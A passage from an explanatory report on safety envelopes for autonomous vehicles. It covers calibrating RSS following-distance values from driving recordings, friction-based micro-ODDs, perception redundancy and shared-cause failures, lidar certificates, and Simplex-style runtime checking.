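Researchers often take the values from recordings of human drivers. Huang, Elli and colleagues did this for Los Angeles in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021). Their data came from three hours of drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles at two freeway locations (Elli, *AV Safety Metrics*, 2021). They extracted the cases of one vehicle following another and called an event safety-critical if the vehicle braked at 4 m/s² or harder, which happened in 0.15% of cases. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best solutions found so far, to search for the four values that brought the RSS distance closest to the gaps people left. As a cross-check, they required the distance fitted to ordinary driving to be at least as long as the gaps in the safety-critical events.

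The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds. In a further test, the researchers replaced it with 0.5 seconds, their assumption for an autonomous vehicle. With the other values from the 30 m/s example, the shorter time cuts the safe distance from 148.2 to 79.1 metres.

Replacing the response time alone like this is questionable. The algorithm fits four values to a single distance, and different combinations can give nearly the same result. At 30 m/s, a response time of 1 second with braking of 4.9 m/s² gives almost the same distance as 0.5 seconds with 4 m/s². Recordings at several speeds help to tell the combinations apart, but the fitted response time of 1.92 seconds may still partly make up for errors in the other three values. If so, shortening it could make the distance too short to be safe.

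A more basic problem is that the method treats the gaps people usually leave as safe. It counts a driver who tailgates as safe until somebody brakes hard. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in American recordings broke a three-second following rule by around 10% on average, and values fitted to such drivers would tend to allow the shorter gaps. Checking the drivers against RSS first doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the values used in the check. Esterle and colleagues found many more breaches of the safe distance than an earlier study had, and they attribute the difference to the reaction time they included in the calculation.

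*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests a change to the formula using 6,146 car-following scenarios, including 223 near crashes, extracted from recordings from Shanghai. The researchers judged the original RSS overly conservative, so they replaced the follower's maximum acceleration with its acceleration a moment earlier, if positive, and added a gap for stationary cars. They built both versions into two car-following controllers. The modified version gave higher average speeds and smaller gaps. RSS also reduced the severity of at least 80% of the near crashes. With one of the modified controllers, the average shortest time to collision rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds in most of them.

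These results are encouraging, but the change weakens the worst case assumed in the proof, since a car that had been holding its speed may accelerate during the response time. Intel considered a similar shortcut, based on whether the follower intends to accelerate, but rejected it because the software would have to detect every unintended acceleration, such as rolling downhill, and because the distance would apply regardless of intent if RSS became law. Intel suggests that capping acceleration at the speed limit might be a better way to shorten the distance.

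Researchers can also start from the distance they want and work backwards. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose the follower's braking so that RSS roughly matches a German rule of thumb, under which the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), its values give 53.4 metres, the rule gives 54, and Intel's suggested starting values give 115.8. The paper then applied its values to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) notes that other researchers have selected RSS values directly from those recordings.

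Intel chose the sideways values used in the earlier example of two cars side by side. It looked for limits that would let cars 2 metres wide pass each other in lanes 3 metres wide, which leaves half a metre on each side of a car. If sideways acceleration and braking had the same limit, it would have to be below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would take almost 8 seconds. Intel therefore chose 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking. These figures describe how drivers would have to behave for traffic to flow, but cars can move sideways much more sharply, and a driver who swerves will break the limits.

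### Friction, slopes and bends

Recordings of other people's driving cannot show how hard a particular vehicle can brake on a particular road. Koopman and colleagues calculated this limit from the mechanics. The grip between a tyre and the road is at most μ, the coefficient of friction, multiplied by the force pressing them together. On a level road, the maximum deceleration is therefore μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². On a downhill slope at angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards, so the limit falls to g(μ cos θ − sin θ).

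A car whose tyres let it brake at 4 m/s² on a level road can brake at only 3 m/s² on a 10% descent. If the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance in the 30 m/s example rises to 119.2 metres, as it did on the wet road. Turning also uses grip, so if the same car needs 2 m/s² to turn on a level road, it has about 3.5 m/s² left for braking.

The front car's braking limit is harder to establish, because its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Koopman and colleagues note that μ can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof cannot assume a limit on the front car's braking without restricting the tyres people may use. They also reject two ways of handling this uncertainty. Using probability distributions in the formula could lose much of the benefit of a proof, and choosing a "worst" value that is only probably the worst hides the uncertainty.

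### A separate envelope for each situation

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small situations, which they call micro-ODDs, each with its own limits and its own safety envelope. Within each one, engineers calculate the distance from the follower's weakest braking and the front car's strongest. Some of their results for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, are:

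| Front car's braking | Follower at 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | Follower at 0.3–0.4 g | Follower at 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| Above 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

A single envelope for all these conditions would require a following distance of 727.2 metres everywhere, which would limit a lane of 5-metre cars to about 120 vehicles an hour. With separate envelopes, a vehicle with good grip behind an ordinary car needs 40.5 metres, and the lane can carry nearly 2,000 vehicles an hour.

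Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD further only where this would considerably shorten the distance in a common situation, and where the vehicle can tell the situations apart. For example, it may be worth having an envelope just for 54 to 56 mph on a flat, dry dual carriageway, while one very cautious envelope can cover every icy hill. *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness* (Koopman, 2021), a patent application, describes a way to find the boundaries. Engineers widen a situation and recalculate its envelope until the vehicle loses more than a set amount of freedom. The application also provides special envelopes for transitions between situations, when the two sets of rules may conflict.

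The vehicle can also account for what is likely to happen. In near-freezing weather, it might slow down before a bridge even if it has not detected ice. If a ball rolls into the street, the vehicle might switch to an envelope based on the assumption that a child will follow. Using such cues to set the speed past parked cars is more reasonable than assuming either that every car hides a child or that none does.

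The proof for each envelope holds only while the vehicle has selected the right situation, and it selects one by estimating probabilities from its sensors and earlier data. If it estimates its own braking at 0.6–1.0 g when the road allows only 0.3–0.4 g, it will keep a distance of 40.5 metres when it needs 100.1. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this might look like moving the uncertainty around, but argue that engineers can prove the envelopes and deal separately with the chance of choosing the wrong one. This separation helps an assessor, who knows where to look. But if a learned component estimates the grip, the information used on the road once again depends on training data.

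### Whether the training data have returned

Most of these numbers come from data, so the rule still depends partly on data, though much less than a trained driving system does. People fixed the form of the rule beforehand, and the data supply only four values. An assessor also knows how changing each value affects the distance, whereas nobody can predict how another ten thousand images will change a pedestrian detector. The distance always increases with a longer response time, harder acceleration, weaker braking by the follower or stronger braking by the front car.

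A value's independence from the training data depends on the kind of data used to set it. Physical measurements, such as braking tests on a wet track, don't record driving habits. They can still share gaps with the training data if the company tests its brakes and collects its images in the same sunny place, with the same new tyres. Engineers can correct this by testing worn tyres on ice. But measurements can't settle every value, because they show how hard the car in front could brake, not whether the car behind should plan for braking that hard.

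General records of human driving, such as the Los Angeles and highD recordings, don't depend on the developer's cameras or labels, and outsiders can repeat the calculation. However, they may contain the same habits as the doer's training data. If drivers tailgate in both, the doer will learn to tailgate and the envelope will allow it. Both can also lack the same events, since three hours of recordings on two freeways will include few emergencies and probably no ice.

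The developer's own training set is the worst source for these numbers, because the envelope can then share all the doer's gaps. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that predicts how other road users will move, infers RSS limits on acceleration, braking and sideways movement from their recorded paths and builds those limits into its training. This is a reasonable way to improve predictions, but an envelope with limits from the same recordings would be a poor check on those predictions. If the perception software that labelled a developer's recordings often missed motorcycles, the recordings would contain few labelled examples of motorcycles braking, and both doer and envelope would be wrong about them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats two supposedly independent parts.

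To keep the sources apart, developers need to record who collected the data behind each value, where and when they collected it, how they turned it into a number, and whether the doer trained on any of it. They should also freeze the values before testing the doer. A doer that usually follows at 45 metres would constantly break the example's envelope if the follower's assumed braking were 4 m/s², but would satisfy it at 6 m/s². A developer who wants to reduce needless braking might raise the value after seeing the results. The change may be legitimate if new brake tests support it, but the developer should have to justify it and repeat the safety tests.

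Someone outside the company should also review the values. The Institute of Automated Mobility's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes an Arizona project to choose values for safety measures from existing American recordings. Choosing them in a shared institute is better than leaving each company to use its private data, but Mobileye is a member, and the project draws on Mobileye's own model. A reviewer with no vehicle or model to sell would be more convincing.

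### Learning the envelope itself

Leung and colleagues would let data shape the boundary between safe and unsafe, beyond supplying a few fixed values. In simplified form, the method they used to compare safety models, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, gives each starting state z a safety value:

V(z) = max over A's actions, min over B's actions, of the smallest ℓ reached

Here ℓ is the distance between the cars' bodies, which is negative if they overlap. As in the worst-case game described earlier, car A tries to avoid a collision and car B tries to cause one. The state is unsafe if V is negative.

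Leung and colleagues suggest learning the actions available to each car, how the cars react to each other, or the measure ℓ, which could rate a head-on collision as worse than a glancing one. Learning the available actions resembles calibration. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 65 metres apart, and the follower has the values from the example. If the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s², V is −14.1 metres and the state is unsafe. If the limit inferred from the recordings is 6 m/s², V is 4.6 metres and the same state is safe.

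Learning the limit allows it to vary with the circumstances. For instance, a driver may reasonably move into the oncoming lane for a moment when something blocks the road, though this would otherwise be irresponsible. Fixed rules handle such exceptions badly. The method also keeps the equations of motion, so the permitted actions must be consistent with the safety measure. A network that only labelled situations "safe" or "unsafe" would lack this protection.

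Leung and colleagues recognise that driving recordings may not be enough, because they don't show whether a manoeuvre was acceptable or what the driver should have done instead. They propose asking people to label situations and having policymakers list the kinds of situation the data must cover. The labels would then contain the labellers' opinions about safety. Dangerous situations would also be the hardest to learn from, since they are rare in ordinary traffic, judging by the 0.15% in Los Angeles. The 2021 paper doesn't test how well this works.

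The numbers in a learned envelope depend on training data, and its definition of danger can too. If the learner produces only a braking limit for each type of road and weather, an assessor can still read the limits and object to one. If a network learns ℓ, part of the definition of danger exists only as the network's weights, and the assessor faces the same difficulty as with the pedestrian detector. A developer could keep a written envelope as a minimum and let the learned one only add distance. That would preserve the written guarantee, but the vehicle could no longer get past the blocked road by using what it had learned.

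## Telling the checker what is on the road

Even with well-chosen numbers, a checker cannot apply the envelope until it has a list of nearby road users. The vehicle's sensors supply only raw signals. A camera produces several million brightness values per image, a lidar (a laser scanner) a cloud of points where its beams hit something, and a radar echoes. Some component has to turn these signals into road users with positions, speeds and types, and in most designs that component is learned from training data. This is probably the hardest step in separating the definition of safety from the training data.

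### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers can write the car-following rule as a formula because its inputs are distances and speeds, but nobody has a formula for determining from an image's pixels whether it shows a pedestrian. Images of a man in a dark coat at night and a child half hidden by a pushchair may have almost no pixel values in common, while a life-size poster of a pedestrian may match the usual pattern better than either. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers use machine learning for perception because they have no concise statement of what output each input should give.

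Engineers can prove much more about a system when they have a real specification for it. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) contrasts perception with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had already built ACAS Xu as a large table that maps sensor measurements to manoeuvres, so researchers who replaced the table with a neural network knew what the network should do and could try to prove that it did. Bloomfield and colleagues see no way to write comparable constraints for cameras, lidar or the software that combines their data.

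Researchers can specify pointwise robustness without defining a pedestrian. A network is pointwise robust at a given image if it gives the same answer for every image within a small numerical distance of it. But the network may have misclassified the original image, and nobody can list all the images a vehicle will encounter. Numerical distance is also a poor guide to what people see, since two altered images can be equally far from the original even if one looks identical to it and the other obviously different. Bloomfield and colleagues could not find any claim about an autonomous vehicle's safety that pointwise robustness would support.

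### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that the ADS detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. The software's designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

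The vehicle had enough time to stop. At about 70 km/h it would cover roughly 109 metres in 5.6 seconds. A car that responds in half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s² can stop from that speed in 41 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensing error. A system can miss an object, detect a "ghost" that isn't there, measure a position or speed wrongly, or misinterpret what it detects, such as the colour of a traffic light. The errors in Tempe were mainly misinterpretations. An envelope is vulnerable to misinterpretations because its assumptions depend on the type of road user. Under RSS, for example, a vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for a car will apply the wrong acceleration limits and possibly the wrong priority.

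Small errors of position can matter just as much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the car's lane and the car cannot change lanes, it must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is beside the road, the car can carry on. These two positions may be only 5 metres apart, about 3% of the distance, so a perception system can meet a high accuracy target and still misinform the checker about whether the vehicle is in the lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose measuring sideways positions relative to the lane, but the checker then also has to know where the lane is.

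### Sharing the learned perception

The checker can use the same perception as the doer, provided that perception errors are shown to be rare enough. RSS takes this approach, which has the advantage of not requiring a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count an error as safety-critical only if it changes whether the envelope classes the situation as dangerous. A miss is a dangerous situation that the system takes for a safe one, and a ghost is the reverse. Ghosts count as safety errors because a vehicle that brakes hard at high speed for no reason may be hit from behind.

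Their target is again one in a billion hours, which is far too rare to test directly, so they propose three subsystems that different engineers build with different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar. The vehicle treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three classify it as safe, so it overlooks a danger only if at least two miss it at the same time.

Let p be the highest probability that a subsystem has a miss in a given hour, and assume that the same limit applies to ghosts. If the subsystems err independently, any two of them both miss with a probability of at most p². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by multiplying this by a constant c. Three subsystems form three pairs, so the probability of a joint miss is at most 3cp². Ghosts add the same amount, and the total is:

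P(safety-critical error) ≤ 6cp²

With full independence (c = 1), this bound reaches one in a billion when p is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error in 77,000 hours. The paper's estimate of data "of the order of" 10⁵ hours, instead of 10⁹, comes from this calculation. For 95% confidence, testers would need about three times as long without an error, or 230,000 hours per subsystem. They can use recordings of human drivers and replay them after each major update instead of driving the distance again.

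Under the two-out-of-three vote, the vehicle will drive on if only the camera detects a child in the road. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes simpler ways to combine channels, including a logical OR, which accepts an object if any one channel reports it. All three channels would then have to miss the child, but any channel's ghost would make the vehicle brake. If each channel produced a ghost once in 10,000 hours, the fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in the earlier mileage example would brake unnecessarily about twice a day in total. That may be acceptable on city streets, but less so on a motorway.

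### What a shared cause does to the numbers

The case for 10⁵ hours depends almost entirely on c. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss an object once in 10,000 hours. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. This is slightly cautious, because the two misses might be minutes apart. Now suppose 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes both channels miss at once. These shared misses alone occur 10⁻⁶ times an hour, a hundred times as often, which raises c in the RSS formula from 1 to about 100.

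The table shows how many hours testers need to drive without a failure to be 95% confident in each claim, and how long the same robotaxi fleet would take to drive those hours.

| Claim | Failure-free hours | Time for 1,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses at most 10⁻⁴ times an hour | 30,000 | 5 days |
| Two channels jointly miss at most 10⁻⁶ times an hour | 3 million | 15 months |
| Two channels jointly miss at most 10⁻⁸ times an hour | 300 million | 120 years |
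| Each RSS subsystem is good enough, if all errors are independent | 230,000 | 5 weeks |
| Each RSS subsystem is good enough, if 1% of each pair's errors share a cause | 180 million | 74 years |
| The complete RSS system meets its target, tested directly | 3 billion | 1,200 years |

If 1% of errors have a shared cause, the testing required therefore rises from five weeks to 74 years. With subsystems that err once in 77,000 hours, the RSS target allows no more than about one error in 77,000 to have a shared cause. To measure such a small proportion, testers would need at least 77,000 errors, which would take about six billion hours to collect. Testing the independence assumption would take at least as long as the testing it saves, so developers have to justify it from what they know about the sensors.

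Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different types of sensor may make errors that are close to independent. Radar works in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for hazards, whereas a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar detects "ghosts", objects that aren't there, in reflections from droplets or flakes. Because misses and ghosts are separate kinds of error, the two sensors may still be close to independent for each kind. They add that the vehicle will drive slowly when its lidar detects many ghosts, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

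This argument is reasonable for sensors, although thick fog can weaken the lidar's reflection from a real person so that both channels miss her. More importantly, the argument doesn't cover the software that interprets the sensor data. A developer may train the camera and lidar networks on recordings of the same streets. If those recordings contain no wheelchair users, both networks may fail to recognise one, even though their sensors work on different physical principles.

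Sharing labels between the camera and lidar networks is even worse. If annotators draw boxes on the camera images and software copies the boxes to the lidar data, a person the annotators overlook is unlabeled in both, and both networks learn to treat similar people as background. If the testers' labels are made the same way, the error count will omit the resulting misses, and the 230,000 hours could pass without a recorded failure.

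Part 2 of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends that developers measure the correlation between failures where they can and never assume that failures are independent. It suggests using different training sets, software tools and sensor manufacturers. Channels can easily become connected. The project's own test vehicle, a modified golf cart, prioritized the lidar's distance measurements only if its object-recognition channels had detected a vehicle, so the lidar's contribution depended partly on learned recognition.

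The project also found that retraining a network can introduce new errors even when it improves overall accuracy. Researchers retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. If a camera network changed in a similar way, its new errors might include objects that the lidar also misses, and the pair could become less safe even though the camera network had improved. The researchers did not test this on a vehicle.

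### Giving the checker simpler sensing of its own

Another option is to give the checker a separate perception system that is simple enough to analyse. *Perception Simplex* (2022) does this with lidar and the Depth Clustering algorithm, which separates the ground from whatever stands on it. The algorithm uses geometry and has no training data. It also doesn't identify objects, so a wheelchair user and a wall both count simply as obstacles.

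The main result is a guarantee about which obstacles the algorithm will detect. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, summarise it as a straight line. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Suppose, with invented values, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The checker will detect anything at least 1 metre tall within 80 metres, and anything at least half a metre tall within 30 metres. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the vehicle can travel at up to 101 km/h and still stop for the taller obstacle, but only 58 km/h for the shorter one. The developers therefore have to decide how small an obstacle the vehicle must be able to stop for, and an assessor can read that decision directly from the speed limit.

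The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. Bansal and colleagues note that it also holds for obstacles moving away, because this only gives the vehicle more room, but people and vehicles that cross the road remain an open problem. *Perception Simplex* also acknowledges that its model covers only the separation of ground from obstacles, not the features that reduce false detections and draw boundaries around individual objects.

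Jackson and colleagues considered a checker with simplified perception and decided against it. They want a checker to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions), and they argue that a conventional checker can have only two of these properties. In falling snow, for example, a checker that brakes whenever 10% of lidar points are too close may still miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer points than that. Raising the threshold to 90% will make it miss far more, while a lower threshold will make it brake for snow on an empty road. The checker could filter out the snowflakes, but someone would then have to verify the filter's complicated code.

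*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar difficulty in aircraft. A simple range check may not show whether a learned function's output is safe, but a more elaborate monitor is harder to verify. These arguments are practical, and a better lidar or algorithm could improve the trade-off. Jackson and colleagues also accept that a checker can be useful without having all three properties.

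Bansal and colleagues tried to make their checker more tolerant by letting it use one learned output, the positions of the lane boundaries. When the doer has missed an obstacle, the checker brakes if the obstacle is in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the accelerator if it is in the next lane, and ignores it if it is further away.

The tests ran in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. Replaying the doer's actions from an empty road imitated a missed obstacle. With an obstacle in the lane, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs without a checker and in none of the ten runs with either kind of checker. With an obstacle beside the lane, no vehicle crashed, but the *Perception Simplex* vehicle completed only one of its ten runs because it stopped unnecessarily. The vehicle whose checker had the lane boundaries completed seven. Ten runs per test are too few to establish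 a crash rate, so the case for safety depends on the detection guarantee. The simulation mainly shows how much unnecessary braking the lane boundaries prevented.

Standards normally keep unverified learned outputs out of safety components, so Bansal and colleagues had to justify the exception. They allow the checker to use a learned output only if it neither feeds into the doer's obstacle detector nor depends on it. They then calculate what happens when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a dangerous action, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault disables the checker. The probability of a dangerous action is then:

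- f₁ with *Perception Simplex*, which doesn't use the lane boundaries
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with a checker that uses them
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a checker

If all three probabilities were 0.5, these would be 50%, 62.5% and 75%. Bansal and colleagues consider the increase acceptable because a vehicle that misjudges its lane is in danger with or without a checker, and neither design guarantees safety in that case.

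The weak point is how often both faults occur together. In the simulation, the lane boundaries and obstacle detections came from a single network, TransFuser++, trained end to end. Bansal and colleagues treat the two outputs as independent because neither uses the other. But if the outputs share the network's earlier layers, low sun or a gap in the training data could cause errors in both at once. The vehicle would then miss a pedestrian and place her in the wrong lane, and the checker would ignore an obstacle for which the simpler design would have braked. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence about joint failures as well as a diagram of how the components connect and which outputs each one uses.

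### Making the doer supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues use the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In their design, the doer can use any learned perception, but it must support each action with a certificate, a small set of sensor readings showing that the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the doer can choose which readings to include but cannot fabricate any.

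To continue in its lane, for example, the doer must supply lidar points that cover the whole cross-section of the lane ahead. Each point is physical evidence that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker tests whether every point is beyond the stopping distance, the points reach the edges of the lane, and the gaps between them are small enough. If all three are true, no obstacle taller and wider than the largest permitted gaps can be closer than the stopping distance.

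This approach works in snow. The doer can filter out the snowflakes with an algorithm of any complexity, which leaves small holes in the pattern of points. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes it, the hole will be too large and the checker will reject the certificate. A person the doer's network fails to recognise also leaves too large a hole, because her body blocks the beams however the network labels her. A gap in the training data may therefore cause an unnecessary stop, but it cannot produce false evidence that the lane is clear.

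Jackson and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the checker accepted certificates when there was enough space ahead. When they altered the doer so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for branches, the checker rejected the certificate. The checker took 32 lines of code, which the researchers proved correct by hand. The doer's filtering took 2,162 lines, mostly in two general-purpose libraries, and the code that builds the certificate took only 98. A conventional checker that filtered snow in the same way would need equivalent filtering code, and that code would have to be verified.

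The certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss an object that is tall but very thin. The lidar also limits how small the gaps can be. Beams 2 degrees apart vertically are 1.7 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres, so no certificate at that distance could rule out a child. Beams 0.2 degrees apart would reduce the gap to 17 centimetres.

A certificate also shows only that a particular strip of road is empty at a particular moment. If the doer has misjudged where its lane is, it may supply good evidence that the wrong strip is empty. Jackson and colleagues designed further certificates for lane markings, including one that uses lidar to check that the supposed markings are on the ground, but they had not formally verified these. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands would be hard to use as the doer, because it might produce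 no explicit reasons from which to build a certificate.

### Watching for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also leave the perception network unchanged and add a monitor that raises an alarm when the network may be unreliable. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish monitors of the environment, such as one that detects bad weather, from those that track the network's internal state or its behaviour. A behaviour monitor can use a written rule, while internal-state monitors usually compare the network's current state with its states during training.

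Cheng and colleagues describe several designs of the latter kind. One records which neurons in the network are on for each training image, and rejects a decision if the current pattern is not in the record. Another compares the network's most recent classifications with those from a longer period to detect changes in the mix of objects on the road. A third runs the network many times with different neurons switched off at random. If 10 runs out of 100 give a different answer from the rest, the monitor estimates that the majority answer is 90% certain.

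These are reasonable ways to notice trouble but a poor basis for a safety guarantee. Cheng and colleagues give no detection rates for them, and Bansal and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates can flag a doubtful output but don't guarantee anything. A network can also be wrong about an image that produces a familiar pattern. If it confuses a seated person with a bicycle, its neurons may activate as they would for an ordinary bicycle, and the monitor will not raise an alarm. One unusual pedestrian also would not noticeably change the mix of objects.

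The monitor can also raise false alarms. A layer with 40 neurons has about a trillion possible on-off patterns, and a million training images can produce at most about a millionth of them. Engineers therefore have to decide how closely a new pattern must resemble an old one for the monitor to accept it. If the monitor examines ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in a thousand, it will raise 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require several alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts, but it would then respond later to a real problem.

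Even a monitor that worked well would depend on the training data, as SMIRK's safety cage does, because "unfamiliar" means unlike that data. Such monitors are more useful for detecting that the vehicle has left its ODD. Fog or a dirty lens affects thousands of consecutive images, which gives the monitor time to detect the problem, and a false alarm is less serious if the vehicle only slows down.

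### Tracking objects without naming them

How much a checker needs learned perception depends on which rule it enforces. In Tempe, it would have been enough to know that something solid was moving steadily towards the vehicle's path. A checker that ignored labels and tracked only positions would have kept the woman's earlier positions when the doer reclassified her, and could have used them to predict that she would cross in front of the vehicle.

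The tracking matters because a rule against driving into solid objects is not enough by itself. Suppose a person walks into the lane of a car travelling at 70 km/h, 1.5 seconds before it would reach her. The car is then 29 metres away and needs 41 metres to stop. If the checker reacts only when she enters the lane, the car will still hit her at about 43 km/h. To avoid the collision, the checker has to react to her sideways movement while she is still outside the lane. *Perception Simplex* and the lidar certificate don't yet do this, although radar and successive lidar scans can provide the speed measurements needed.

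The checker can also handle car-following without labels. It can assume that no moving object ahead, whether a car or a lorry, will brake harder than 10 m/s², the limit in Germany's rules. In the motorway example, this adds only about 11 metres to the following distance.

Labels are more valuable when the object is standing still. A lidar may detect something a metre tall at the kerb, 1.5 metres from the vehicle's path, without showing whether it is a bollard or a child. If the checker assumes that the object could step out at walking pace, the vehicle must pass it at no more than 25 km/h, as it would a parked bus. Slowing down for every bollard would make city driving very slow. Developers could let the checker look up bollards on a surveyed map, so that it would not need learned recognition for objects that were there during the survey, but the vehicle would still have to slow down for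 anything new.

Right of way depends even more on meaning, since a red light and a green light have the same shape. Cheng and colleagues mention that a traffic light can transmit its state by radio, which would let a checker confirm the colour without interpreting an image. That would work only at junctions with a transmitter, and it wouldn't tell the checker when a police officer is waving traffic through a red light.

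## Enforcing the envelope while the vehicle drives

Once the checker has its list of road users, it has to apply the envelope perhaps ten times a second. Each cycle begins when the doer proposes a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified example from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The trajectory has five points, two seconds apart, over which the car travels about 45 metres and slows from 7.0 to 3.9 m/s. Real trajectories typically contain hundreds of points.

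The checker then tests the trajectory against the envelope. If the trajectory passes, the vehicle follows it for a tenth of a second, until the doer has proposed another. If it fails, the checker either alters it until it passes, or rejects it and starts the fallback.

### The Simplex design

This arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software safely while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine.

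*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort lists. Engineers can prove the slow program correct but not the fast one. They let the fast one only reorder the items, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program instead, so the list always comes out sorted, however bad the fast program is.

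There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so Simplex tests whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The monitor rejects the command if the simple controller might not recover, and otherwise allows it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise.

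Sha also requires that the architecture keep faults in the complex component from corrupting the simple one and ensure that the simple one always runs on time. For example, if a doer and checker share a computer, a doer stuck in a loop must not be able to take the processor time that the checker needs.

### Acting while the fallback can still work

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It still satisfies a rule against collisions because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Braking at 6 m/s², the car would need about 167 metres to stop.

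The checker also has to allow for the time until its next check. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 6 m/s² without delay, stopping the car in 33.3 metres. If the doer accelerates at 2 m/s² for another tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres and then needs 34 metres to stop, so the checker can permit this only if the gap is at least 36 metres. A checker that ran once a second would need a gap of 61.3 metres. If the checker triggered the fallback only when the gap was 30 metres, a car travelling at 20 m/s would hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

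*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin. Engineers find the states from which the fallback can recover, then shrink that set according to how fast the state can change and how long a cycle lasts.

The region depends on the fallback as well as the obstacle. On a wet road where the fallback can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 66.7 metres to stop, so the checker has to interrupt the same doer much sooner. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats how well this region is known as the main limit on safe switching.

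Engineers can calculate the region in advance or have the vehicle simulate its fallback in every cycle. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, calculating it in advance leaves less work for the vehicle's computer but may be intractable for a complicated system. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, although small errors matter more the further ahead the vehicle simulates. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies the second method to autonomous vehicles. The vehicle switches to its safety controller if its reachable set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

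*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) uses run-time checks so that nobody has to prove the fallback controller safe in advance. Like the fail-safe planner described earlier, some designs of this kind keep a verified manoeuvre in reserve in case a check doesn't finish in time.

### Switching or correcting

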